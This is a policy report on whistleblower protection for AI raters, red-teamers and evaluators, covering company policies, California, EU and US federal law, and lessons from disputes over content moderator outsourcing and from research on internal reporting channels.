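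Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google's Code of Conduct applies to employees and the extended workforce and bans retaliation. In the 2025 survey, Google gave the same broad list of protected people as Anthropic but said that contractors had fewer reporting channels.

Google also claimed the best deadlines of the three. It told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, people may take the matter to its leadership or to a regulator. These are good terms, but a contract reviewer who cannot read the internal policy will not know when Google has missed a deadline. Google could publish that part of the policy without revealing secrets.

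Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for people to report AI risks, anonymously if they wished. All reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. These people would have the power to act on the reports, but Meta would need another recipient for a report about either of them.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores these policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The items come from ISO's whistleblowing standard, the EU's whistleblowing law and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, with some additions about AI. The institute bases the scores on public documents and the companies' answers to its survey, and gives zero when it has no information. A panel of outside experts then considers the scores alongside other evidence when it grades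 each company's governance.

The items fall into five groups, which count equally towards the average:

- reporting channels and who may use them
- protection from retaliation
- how the company investigates
- how it checks that the system works
- protection for reports specific to AI safety.

The institute used the same items in its previous edition, which was based on evidence up to November 2025. In that edition, Google scored 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. In July 2026, Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI was still at 1.0, and the French company Mistral and three Chinese developers scored between 0 and 0.5.

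The order of the top three means very little. OpenAI got full marks for two-way anonymous reporting in the earlier edition and zero in July, although it promised in its January policy that staff can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. A 10 on that item would have raised its average to 5.6. Google got 10 for each of the four items on AI safety but 9 for the group. If the group score had been 10, Google would have come first with 5.8.

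Scores on individual items are more useful. OpenAI's score for the range of people it protects rose from 3 to 7 between the two editions. In July, Google and Meta scored 10 on this item and Anthropic scored 9. But the item makes up only a fortieth of the total, so a company could leave out every contract reviewer with almost no effect on its total score. The item also combines contractors with shareholders, job applicants and others, so a rater cannot tell from a score of 7 whether the policy covers her.

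In both editions, every company scored zero for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation and for measuring how well its system works. Contract reviewers, who move between projects, are especially likely to need that monitoring. Some of the zeros may be unfair, because a company could do these things without telling anyone. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI and may be unsympathetic to that explanation, but reviewers can't rely on safeguards they don't know about.

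A good score does not guarantee good treatment either. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions, while the company continued to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a book criticizing it. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies specifically. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for staff at AI companies, explains its main terms. The law applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a threshold that only the largest models reach.

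The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition would cover a developer's safety lead but not its salespeople. It would also exclude raters who work for a supplier and freelance red-teamers, even if they spend all day looking for dangerous behaviour. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly, to include contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess the risk of critical harm.

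Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports but does not have to prove it. The developer may not retaliate against her or use a contract to stop her from reporting.

The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI system must also do one of a few listed things, such as escape its developer's control or help someone make a chemical weapon. A chatbot that explains how to make a poisonous gas from household products might not qualify, because the gas might only be able to hurt the people in one room.

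The law also protects a report only if it goes to a listed recipient: California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not listed, so a safety researcher who tells METR that her company hid a test result may have no protection under SB 53. This is a serious gap now that evaluators work inside developers. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 blame their contact with evaluators, though OpenAI disputes this. Adding approved evaluators to the list would help if they were required to keep the employee's name secret.

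Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. AIWI notes that OpenAI promises an update within 30 days in its policy but does not mention monthly ones. OpenAI must still send monthly updates to anyone the law covers. AIWI adds that OpenAI does not limit its anonymous channel to particular employees, and hopes this means the company treats all employees as covered.

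An older California law protects many more people, but only if they report a suspected legal violation. It covers any employee in the state who reports to a government body, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. It has become more useful for AI reviewers because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. As Kodama and Chen explain, an employee who reports that her company broke its published safety policy is therefore reporting a suspected legal violation. The same is true if she reports that it made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

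The older law probably protects contract reviewers too. The passage that Kodama and Chen quote covers a violation of "state or federal statute" and does not require the employer to have committed it. A rater employed by a California supplier could then tell the attorney general that a developer had broken its safety framework, and the supplier could not lawfully dismiss her for it. An evaluator at a California nonprofit would have the same protection from dismissal by the nonprofit. But neither could use this law to make the developer give her employer more work.

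A freelancer normally has no such claim. But California applies a strict test before a company may treat someone as self-employed, so some people with freelance contracts are legally employees. A red-teamer who works on one company's projects all year, under its direction, might be one of them, though she would probably have to prove it after losing the work.

Illinois has drafted protections modeled on California's. The Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois measure, SB 315, with almost the same terms for covered employees, including an anonymous channel and monthly updates. It also uses California's definition of a covered employee, whose main weakness is that it leaves out most of the people who review AI systems for a living.

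### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, protects people who discover a breach through their work, whatever their job title, and have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. The list in OpenAI's appendix for the EU includes contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, former employees, job applicants and people who help someone make a report. A rater employed by a supplier and a freelance red-teamer can both qualify.

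The directive covers breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that act, and Kodama and Chen say this protection became enforceable in August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. For example, a reviewer who learns that a developer concealed such an incident could report it under the directive.

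A covered reviewer can use the company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. These deadlines are longer than OpenAI's targets for misconduct reports, but they are legally binding and also apply to AI safety reports that concern a breach.

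The European Commission's AI Office is the main authority for general-purpose models. It opened a secure online reporting tool in November 2025, according to Transformer. Until August 2026, the directive did not protect people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act.

The law protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances. A reviewer is protected if she has already reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. She is also protected if she has good reason to think that the authority would expose her to retaliation or that somebody would destroy the evidence. A red-teamer who posts her findings online because the company took a week to reply would probably lose her protection.

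The directive also protects outside evaluators in ways that American law mostly doesn't. It covers organisations connected with the person who made the report, and it counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation. If an employee of a European evaluator reports a developer to the AI Office, the developer cannot lawfully respond by ending the evaluator's contract. Once the employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the developer has to prove that it had another reason for what it did. It would still be difficult to win a case about not being invited to do an evaluation, since developers often have several evaluators to choose from.

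But the directive does not cover every problem a reviewer might find. A badly written scoring guide, for example, may lead to unsafe answers without breaching the AI Act. The rater with the dishonest team lead would have a stronger case if her scores fed into a risk assessment that the act requires, though she may not know whether they do. Raters employed by a local supplier in Africa or Asia would probably find it hard to enforce the directive against that supplier, even if Europeans use the model they judge.

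Some developers have also accepted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but not Meta. Kodama and Chen describe the code's rule against retaliation as protecting employees, but the text they quote covers "any person" who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company. That would include a freelance red-teamer and perhaps an evaluator.

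The code does not require her to identify a breach of the law either. If she reasonably believed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, she could tell the AI Office without first finding out which article of the act applied. But the developer made the promise to the Commission, not to her, so she may be unable to sue if the developer breaks it. The promise also does not bind the supplier that pays her. The companies also agreed to tell their workers about their whistleblower policies every year, and could ask suppliers to pass this information on to raters.

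### Federal law in the United States

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers, but a few general laws can help. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a rule that forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible violation of securities law to the SEC. The rule specifically bans enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. It protects freelancers as well as employees, and the SEC has enforced it against private companies.

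To report a concern to the SEC, a reviewer needs to connect it with investors. If a developer told investors that outside experts had found its new model safe, and she knows that those experts had warned against releasing it, she could report a possible fraud. If the developer told investors nothing about the model's safety, she might have nothing to report, however dangerous the model was.

The SEC's rule prevents companies from silencing people. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately protects employees from dismissal for reporting securities violations. However, AIWI warns that, under the Supreme Court's Digital Realty decision, this protection does not cover people who report only inside their company. An employee who follows her company's advice and tells her manager first could therefore lose her job before the act protects her. She may want to speak to a lawyer before telling anyone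 at work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of suspected fraud on shareholders. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in Lawson v. FMR that the act also covers employees of private firms that work for listed companies. A supplier's employee who rates models for Google or Meta may therefore have some protection if she tells her manager that false safety scores are misleading investors. The act does not cover privately held developers, but it will apply to more of the industry as AI companies go public.

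Reviewers may also fear that the developer will sue them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including freelancers, immunity from liability under trade secrets law when they report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If a company doesn't, it cannot claim extra damages or legal fees when it sues the person who signed the agreement over a trade secret.

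The immunity does not cover a reviewer who sends test results to a journalist or an evaluator, and it does not stop a supplier from ending the reviewer's contract. The safest first step is probably to take the secret to a lawyer, who can advise whether it reveals a suspected violation.

Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that laws of this kind are poorly suited to the most serious worries about AI. He suggested that protection for reports about public health might cover a report about a model that helps spread a disease, but that it is less clear whether it would cover one about a model that is dangerously good at persuading people.

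A bill in the Senate, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help close this gap. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, it would protect people who report a security hole or safety failure in an AI system to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Someone who lost her job for making a report could be reinstated with twice the pay she had missed. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office also criticised the restrictive agreements that discourage current and former AI employees from speaking to the government.

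The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups support the bill, but in mid-2026 it was still in the committee that received it on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

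## Lessons from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social network break the company's rules. Many work for outsourcing firms, follow a client's rulebook and have to meet targets for speed and accuracy, much like the raters who score AI models. Newspapers and courts have examined moderators' conflicts and complaints for longer than they have examined those of AI raters. People rarely sue or contact a reporter when a system works, so these cases can show how the arrangement fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

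### Facebook's policy team in India

In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public-policy executive in India, had opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a politician from the ruling party. Das's job included lobbying the Indian government. Singh had said that Rohingya Muslim immigrants should be shot, and Facebook staff who police such content had concluded that he broke the rules and counted as a dangerous individual. According to current and former employees, Das told staff that punishing the party's politicians would harm Facebook's business in India.

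Facebook replied that it enforced its rules without regard to party. A spokesman confirmed Das had raised concerns about the political fallout, but said her opposition was not the only reason Singh had kept his account. Facebook banned Singh the following month, and Das left the company in October.

How much she influenced the decision is disputed, but the conflict of interest existed either way. A declaration form would not have revealed it, because the secondary interest was Facebook's own and the company paid her to pursue it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, blamed the company's structure, in which one department was responsible for both setting the platform's rules and keeping governments happy.

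AI developers also lobby governments and sell to them, so this lesson applies to them almost unchanged. Staff who manage those relationships may know something useful, for instance that a decision could put local employees at risk of arrest. They should be able to submit this in writing, but only after the reviewers have recorded whether the model passed. Anyone who then overrides the reviewers has to do so openly, with the original verdict still on file.

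### A Saudi agent at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had looked up private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government. In return he took money and a luxury watch, which he later advertised for $42,000. Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who had already left for Saudi Arabia, with looking up thousands of accounts.

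Neither man was a moderator, but anyone who handles users' data could face the same temptation, including raters who read people's chats with a chatbot. People who take bribes from a government won't disclose them on a form, so it helps more to limit what a reviewer can find. If software hides account names and assigns conversations at random, a rater can't look up a particular dissident. The people who can search the records need the closest checks, and they may work for the developer rather than the supplier.

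### Standing aside at Wikipedia and the Oversight Board

Wikipedia's administrators are volunteers who can block editors and lock pages. On the English edition, they should not use those powers in disputes they are involved in. The policy defines involvement broadly, so a past argument with an editor or about a topic can count, however it ended. An administrator who has dealt with the editor or topic only in an official role is not involved, and even an involved administrator may act in obvious cases such as blatant vandalism.

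Both exceptions suit AI review. A red-teamer who criticised a developer's last model in an official report was doing her job, and the developer shouldn't be able to disqualify her for it. A rater who recognises a user in a conversation could still flag an obvious threat to someone's life before passing the conversation on. But Wikipedia's rule also relies on public logs, where anyone can see who blocked whom. Suppliers keep their logs private, so they would have to pay someone to check them.

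Reviewers with a conflict of interest find it harder to hand work on when few others can do it. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Facebook moderator who saw friends' faces within weeks of starting the job. Outsourcing makes such encounters likely because firms hire moderators for their languages, and the moderators then judge posts from their own communities. The Nairobi office where he worked covered at least 11 African languages, according to an extract from TIME magazine in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. If only two people on a shift speak a language, one recusal leaves nobody to give a second opinion. AI suppliers that work in less common languages will have the same problem and may need a reserve reviewer at another site.

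Meta, Facebook's parent company, has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for its Oversight Board, which reviews a small number of difficult moderation decisions. Members may not have conflicts that could compromise their independent judgement, and a member with a conflict in a particular case must disclose it and stand aside. Meta funds the board through a trust, whose trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case.

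Job security for members of Meta's Oversight Board probably matters more than the recusal rule, because without it every member would have a reason to please Meta. AI developers could offer the same protection to embedded evaluators. The board does not name the members who sat on a panel, which protects them from angry users and governments but also prevents outsiders from checking who recused themselves.

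### Daniel Motaung's case

Moderators at outsourcing firms have much less security than the board. Daniel Motaung, a South African, checked Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a company that describes itself as an "ethical AI" business. He told Context that the first video he had to watch showed a beheading. Sama fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union, according to MediaWell's *Meta Accused of Human Trafficking and Union Busting in Kenya*.

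The workers had threatened to strike within seven days unless pay and conditions improved. *Mark Zuckerberg*, a campaign page from Foxglove, the British group that supports Motaung's lawsuit, states that Sama accused Motaung of putting its relationship with Facebook "at great risk". He also lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya. When TIME published its investigation in 2022, Sama denied that any strike or labour action was taking place and said it valued its employees.

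If Foxglove quotes the accusation fairly, it shows how outsourcing can make even a justified complaint look like an attack on the business. An employer normally weighs a demand for better conditions against its cost, but Sama also had to consider whether the demand would drive away its client. AI suppliers have the same incentive to protect the client relationship when a rater questions a developer's instructions.

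Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) recounts that a month later the companies' lawyers asked for a gag order, arguing that his interviews could prejudice the case. Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it had no company in Kenya and did not employ the moderators.

The courts have so far rejected that argument. In February 2023, a judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. In a related case brought by more than 180 other Sama moderators, a judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because the moderators reviewed posts on Facebook's own software. The Kenya Court of Appeal (2024) heard Meta's appeals in both cases together and let the cases proceed.

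In its latest ruling, in April 2026, the labour court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and told both companies to answer it, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). It also ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination about her sworn statement. The moderators dispute her claims that Meta took no part in hiring or firing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The ruling did not decide who is right. The related case was back in court on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) describes the claims as not yet established.

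About seven years after his dismissal, Motaung has not had a trial. Much of the time since he sued has been spent arguing over whether Meta should be a party to the case. A developer could spare its raters that dispute by agreeing, in its contract with the supplier, to answer retaliation claims in the courts of the country where the raters work.

An AI developer that runs the rating tool can likewise see which raters are getting tasks and which have stopped getting them, even if it has never signed a contract with any of them. It could therefore check for itself whether a supplier has cut off a rater who complained.

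### When the client ends the contract

In January 2023, eight months after Motaung sued, Meta decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many lost the right to work in Kenya. According to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the moderators argue that the redundancies were retaliation for Motaung's petition. Meta maintains that the dismissals were lawful. The moderators also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

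A Kenyan judge ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide psychiatric care. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that appeal judges lifted those orders in 2024 because the first judge had made them without hearing the companies and had set no end date for some of them. That was a reasonable objection, but lifting the orders left the moderators without pay while they waited for a trial.

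A similar dispute reached a court in Barcelona in September 2026. Telus, a Canadian outsourcing firm, had laid off 2,062 people there after Meta ended its moderation contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that, according to the union that brought the case, more than half of them had begun legal action over pay. The union calls the layoffs retaliation and wants the workers rehired. Telus and Meta told the court that the reasons were economic, and Meta's lawyer called its relationship with the contractor "purely commercial". The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy terms. The court did not say when it would decide.

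The number of people who had sued does not show whether the closure was retaliation. Ending a contract removes everyone at the site, so it is a clumsy way to punish complainers, but it may also be a way to get rid of a troublesome site. Comparing a complainer's workload with her colleagues' can't reveal retaliation when they all lose their work. The client's records would be better evidence. If they showed that managers had planned the closure before the complaints began, or had closed sites without complaints at the same time, the economic explanation would be much stronger.

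Before ending a contract at a site with open complaints, AI developers could commit to writing down their reasons and letting an outsider read them. They could also pay for a notice period long enough for an investigator to finish interviewing witnesses, who may otherwise move to other employers or leave the country first. Contracts could also forbid developers and suppliers from keeping informal lists of people not to hire, since a rater who loses her job at one supplier may find that the next one works for the same developer.

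In December 2024, Kenya's President William Ruto said that Sama had approached him about its legal troubles, and he promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". According to Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026), the National Assembly passed amendments in August 2026 aimed at settling who is responsible for outsourced workers, and in late September they were awaiting Ruto's signature. Business groups wanted responsibility to stay largely with the outsourcing firm, while technology workers wanted it to extend to companies that control or benefit from the work.

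Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) explains that the bill makes firms like Sama liable for workers' claims and in effect frees clients like Meta from liability. Although workers would arguably know exactly whom to sue, a supplier often cannot change the targets or material that caused the complaint, because the client sets them, and it may not have the money to pay damages. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, wants tighter regulation of outsourcing for much the same reason.

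### Secrecy and the American settlement

*The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton's investigation for The Verge, describes a Phoenix office where moderators worked on Facebook content for the outsourcing firm Cognizant. They signed agreements that barred them from discussing their work or even confirming that Facebook was the client. Some found it hard to talk to their families about how the job was affecting them.

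Moderators' confidentiality agreements were meant to protect users' personal information and to protect moderators from people angry about deleted posts. Those aims were legitimate, but neither required silence about pay, counselling or targets. The agreements also made it harder for moderators to get help from a court. Selena Scola, a moderator in California, sued Facebook in 2018 over the trauma she said the work had caused. Her complaint left out details of what she had seen because she feared breaching her agreement.

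Facebook settled that case in May 2020 for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, and averaged about $4,600 each before legal fees. Everyone was due at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosed condition could claim much more. Scola had worked for a supplier, so the case shows that a client will sometimes pay for harm to people it does not employ, although no court ruled that Facebook had to.

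In the settlement, Facebook also agreed to give moderators better access to counsellors and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white, and to have suppliers tell moderators how to report a supplier that broke Facebook's workplace standards. AI developers could copy that last term at almost no cost, and it would let raters report problems without going through the company that controls their hours. The settlement did nothing for moderators in Nairobi, some of whom were doing the same work at the time.

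People outside the United States still have reason to be careful. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni describes a newer Kenyan lawsuit in which one worker, identified only by a code name, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who do not obey.

### Raters for OpenAI and Google

Sama also supplied some of the first workers to make ChatGPT safer. In January 2023 TIME reported that about three dozen people in Kenya had labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train software to filter out such material. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said its fee also covered overheads and staff benefits. Workers told TIME that the material had scarred them and that counselling was inadequate, which Sama disputed.

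The contracts ended eight months early, in February 2022. Sama said OpenAI had asked for a separate collection of images and that the instructions later included illegal categories. According to the company, its East African staff alerted executives, who stopped the project and cancelled the rest of the work. OpenAI attributed the illegal images to a miscommunication and said it had never wanted them.

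By Sama's account, staff raised a serious problem, managers listened, and the company gave up a client over it. But most of the people labelling text then moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. The next rater who finds something illegal may hesitate to report it because her colleagues could lose income or their jobs. A supplier could reduce that worry by promising a few months' pay to anyone who loses work when a report ends a project.

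Google's raters had more bargaining power, at least in theory, because many had advanced degrees and worked in the United States. They worked for GlobalLogic, a supplier owned by Hitachi, and assessed Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and job security. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. One said he had lost his job for raising the issue of pay transparency, and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues.

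GlobalLogic had told one rater that the project was winding down, but it declined to comment to WIRED. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audited its suppliers against a code of conduct. Internal documents that WIRED saw suggested a third possible explanation, that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train software that could replace them.

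GlobalLogic kept other raters, so its records could show more than the Barcelona records. Suppose a supplier lays off 200 of 2,000 raters, and 50 of the 2,000 had complained. If complaints made no difference, about five of those 50 would lose their jobs. If 20 did, this would be very unlikely to have happened by chance, and the supplier would need to show another reason, such as that they had worked on the projects that ended. Google could ask for these figures in its audits.

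The raters complained about their instructions as well as their pay. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had told them to stop skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge, and instead to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't. Google replied that raters also judge qualities such as style and format, and that their scores don't directly change its models. That is fair for some tasks, but a rater without medical training could still miss a dangerous error about a drug dose. A complaint about that instruction is a warning about the product, but a supplier that treats it as a labour dispute may never pass it on.

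AI work has not proved a more secure business than moderation. Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but continued to label data for Meta's AI systems. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract in Nairobi, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). A Kenyan proposal described in Radio Generation's *data annotation news* would require both AI companies and outsourcing firms to meet standards for workers' safety and fair treatment. If it covers developers, it would have the opposite effect to the bill on outsourcing.

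### Evidence against the company that pays

The lessons about dependence apply best to AI reviewers, because their contracts are very similar to moderators' contracts and some of the same firms hold them. The lessons about evidence apply less well, because moderators mostly judge what users have done, and most of their complaints concerned their own treatment. An AI reviewer may find that the developer's model is dangerous or that its published test results are false. The developer then has a much stronger reason to keep the reviewer quiet than a platform has to hide one bad post.

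Red-teamers also have more trouble proving their claims than content moderators do. Moderators who lost their jobs could describe their shifts, pay and nightmares from memory, and hundreds of colleagues could confirm their accounts. A red-teamer who loses her access also loses the transcripts, and perhaps only three other people ever saw the model's answer. Saving the records early therefore matters more than it does in a dispute about wages.

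Outsiders can catch some moderation mistakes without help from moderators. A user knows when a platform has deleted her post, and journalists could read Singh's posts. But nobody outside the developer can see a failed test on an unreleased model. If no one acts on a reviewer's report, the people the model might harm have no way to know about the problem.

Because there were many of them, moderators could also threaten to strike, share legal costs and attract reporters. Large teams of raters can do the same, but a freelance virologist who tests models from home may never learn who else is on the project. Even in Nairobi, where more than 100 people acted together, Sama could identify the man who led them.

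## How reporting channels perform, and what happens to people who use them

The moderators' lawsuits show what can happen to people who complain, but not how often it happens or whether a better channel would have helped. Researchers have studied those questions mainly in ordinary companies, by counting internal reports and asking employees what followed. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for people who review AI systems.

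### Two million internal reports

Since 2002, American listed companies have had to run an internal channel for accounting complaints. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined how more than 1,000 of these companies used theirs. NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's reporting software, gave the researchers data on nearly two million reports, but not the text of the reports or anyone's name.

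More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, which includes conflicts of interest and falsified records. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject the law was meant to address. An AI supplier that opens a channel for reporting dangerous answers and altered scores should likewise expect most reports to be about managers and working conditions. It needs staff who can handle those reports, because a rater who got no reply about harassment is unlikely to report a safety problem later.

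Companies that received more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the same two researchers' summary of an earlier version of their study, compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the channel, roughly the gap between average and fairly heavy use. The company with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

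Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems before they reach a court. That is plausible, but nobody assigned companies at random to have busy or quiet channels. Companies with busy channels were also older and more profitable, and among larger companies, those with weak governance used their channels less. Managers who listen to staff probably get more reports and fewer lawsuits, and might do so even if the hotline had no effect. The researchers adjusted for some differences between companies, but willingness to listen is hard to measure.

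*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examines lawsuits in which insiders accused companies of defrauding the US government. Only half of the insiders had told their employer first. They were less likely to do so at companies with weak governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. A low number of reports can therefore result from bad management as well as lead to later trouble.

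The bias could also run the other way. A company with more wrongdoing should get more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of a good channel. We can't tell from these data which effect is larger.

A large AI developer could get better evidence from its own suppliers. If 20 sites are due to get a new reporting channel, the developer could open it at ten sites chosen at random, and at the other ten six months later. During those six months, an auditor who did not know which sites had the channel could check all 20 for altered scores. With so few sites, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but it would be more informative than comparing companies that chose for themselves whether to have a channel.

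### Who exposes corporate fraud

Internal reports contain little information about the cases that companies would rather keep quiet. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales narrowed 2,171 shareholder lawsuits down to 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought it to light.

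Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied. The media and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, and the SEC for 7%. Auditors accounted for 10%, although their job includes checking the accounts. Dyck and colleagues suggest that employees do well because they come across the evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. The same is true in AI, where a rater sees a faulty scoring rule every day and an outside evaluator may have two weeks to find it.

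The true share for employees may be higher than 17%, since a journalist who broke a story could have had a secret tip from one. The figure does not measure how well internal channels work, because the sample leaves out fraud that nobody discovered and problems that companies fixed quietly after an internal report.

In 45% of the fraud cases that employees exposed, the employees did not identify themselves. Among the cases with a named employee, 82% of the employees alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many news stories have repeated that figure, but it describes about 20 cases at most and rests on the employees' own accounts. It also covers only disputes that became public, so it leaves out employees whose managers welcomed their reports and corrected the books.

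Auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who did not, and there was no significant sign that they gained new business in return. Their position is probably the closest parallel to that of an outside evaluator that depends on developers for work.

Financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of what it recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. In health care, where companies often bill the government, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A similar reward for reporting dangerous AI systems might bring out information that now stays hidden. However, it would also give reviewers a financial interest in finding fault, which screening is supposed to prevent. One way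 to address this would be to pay only for reports that a separate body confirms, and to bar anyone with a pending claim from further reviews of the developer they reported.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed how often employees exposed fraud. Over the same period, auditing standards gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The sample ends soon after the law passed, so it may have missed a slower change. Still, the findings suggest that legal protection alone does not persuade people to speak up, and that giving someone a clear duty to look for wrongdoing may help more.

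### How often people report retaliation

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) asked 75,495 employees in 42 countries about the previous year. In the median country, 65% had seen at least one act they considered a breach of the law or company rules. Of those people, 72% had reported it, and 46% of those who reported said they had suffered retaliation.

The survey measured perceived retaliation, so it may have counted bad shifts or missed promotions that had another cause. But it could also understate the problem, because it covered only people with a current job. Anyone who had lost a job for reporting and not found another could not take part. Respondents also had to work at least 20 hours a week for a single employer, which excludes many freelance raters and red-teamers.

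Surveys give different figures even for how many people report misconduct. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which drew on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, found that half of employees who saw misconduct did not report it. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the 46% is best treated as a rough figure.

People can also face pressure before they report. A survey by the accounting firm EY found that 54% of people who had used a hotline at a large organisation had been pressured not to use it, according to Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses*.

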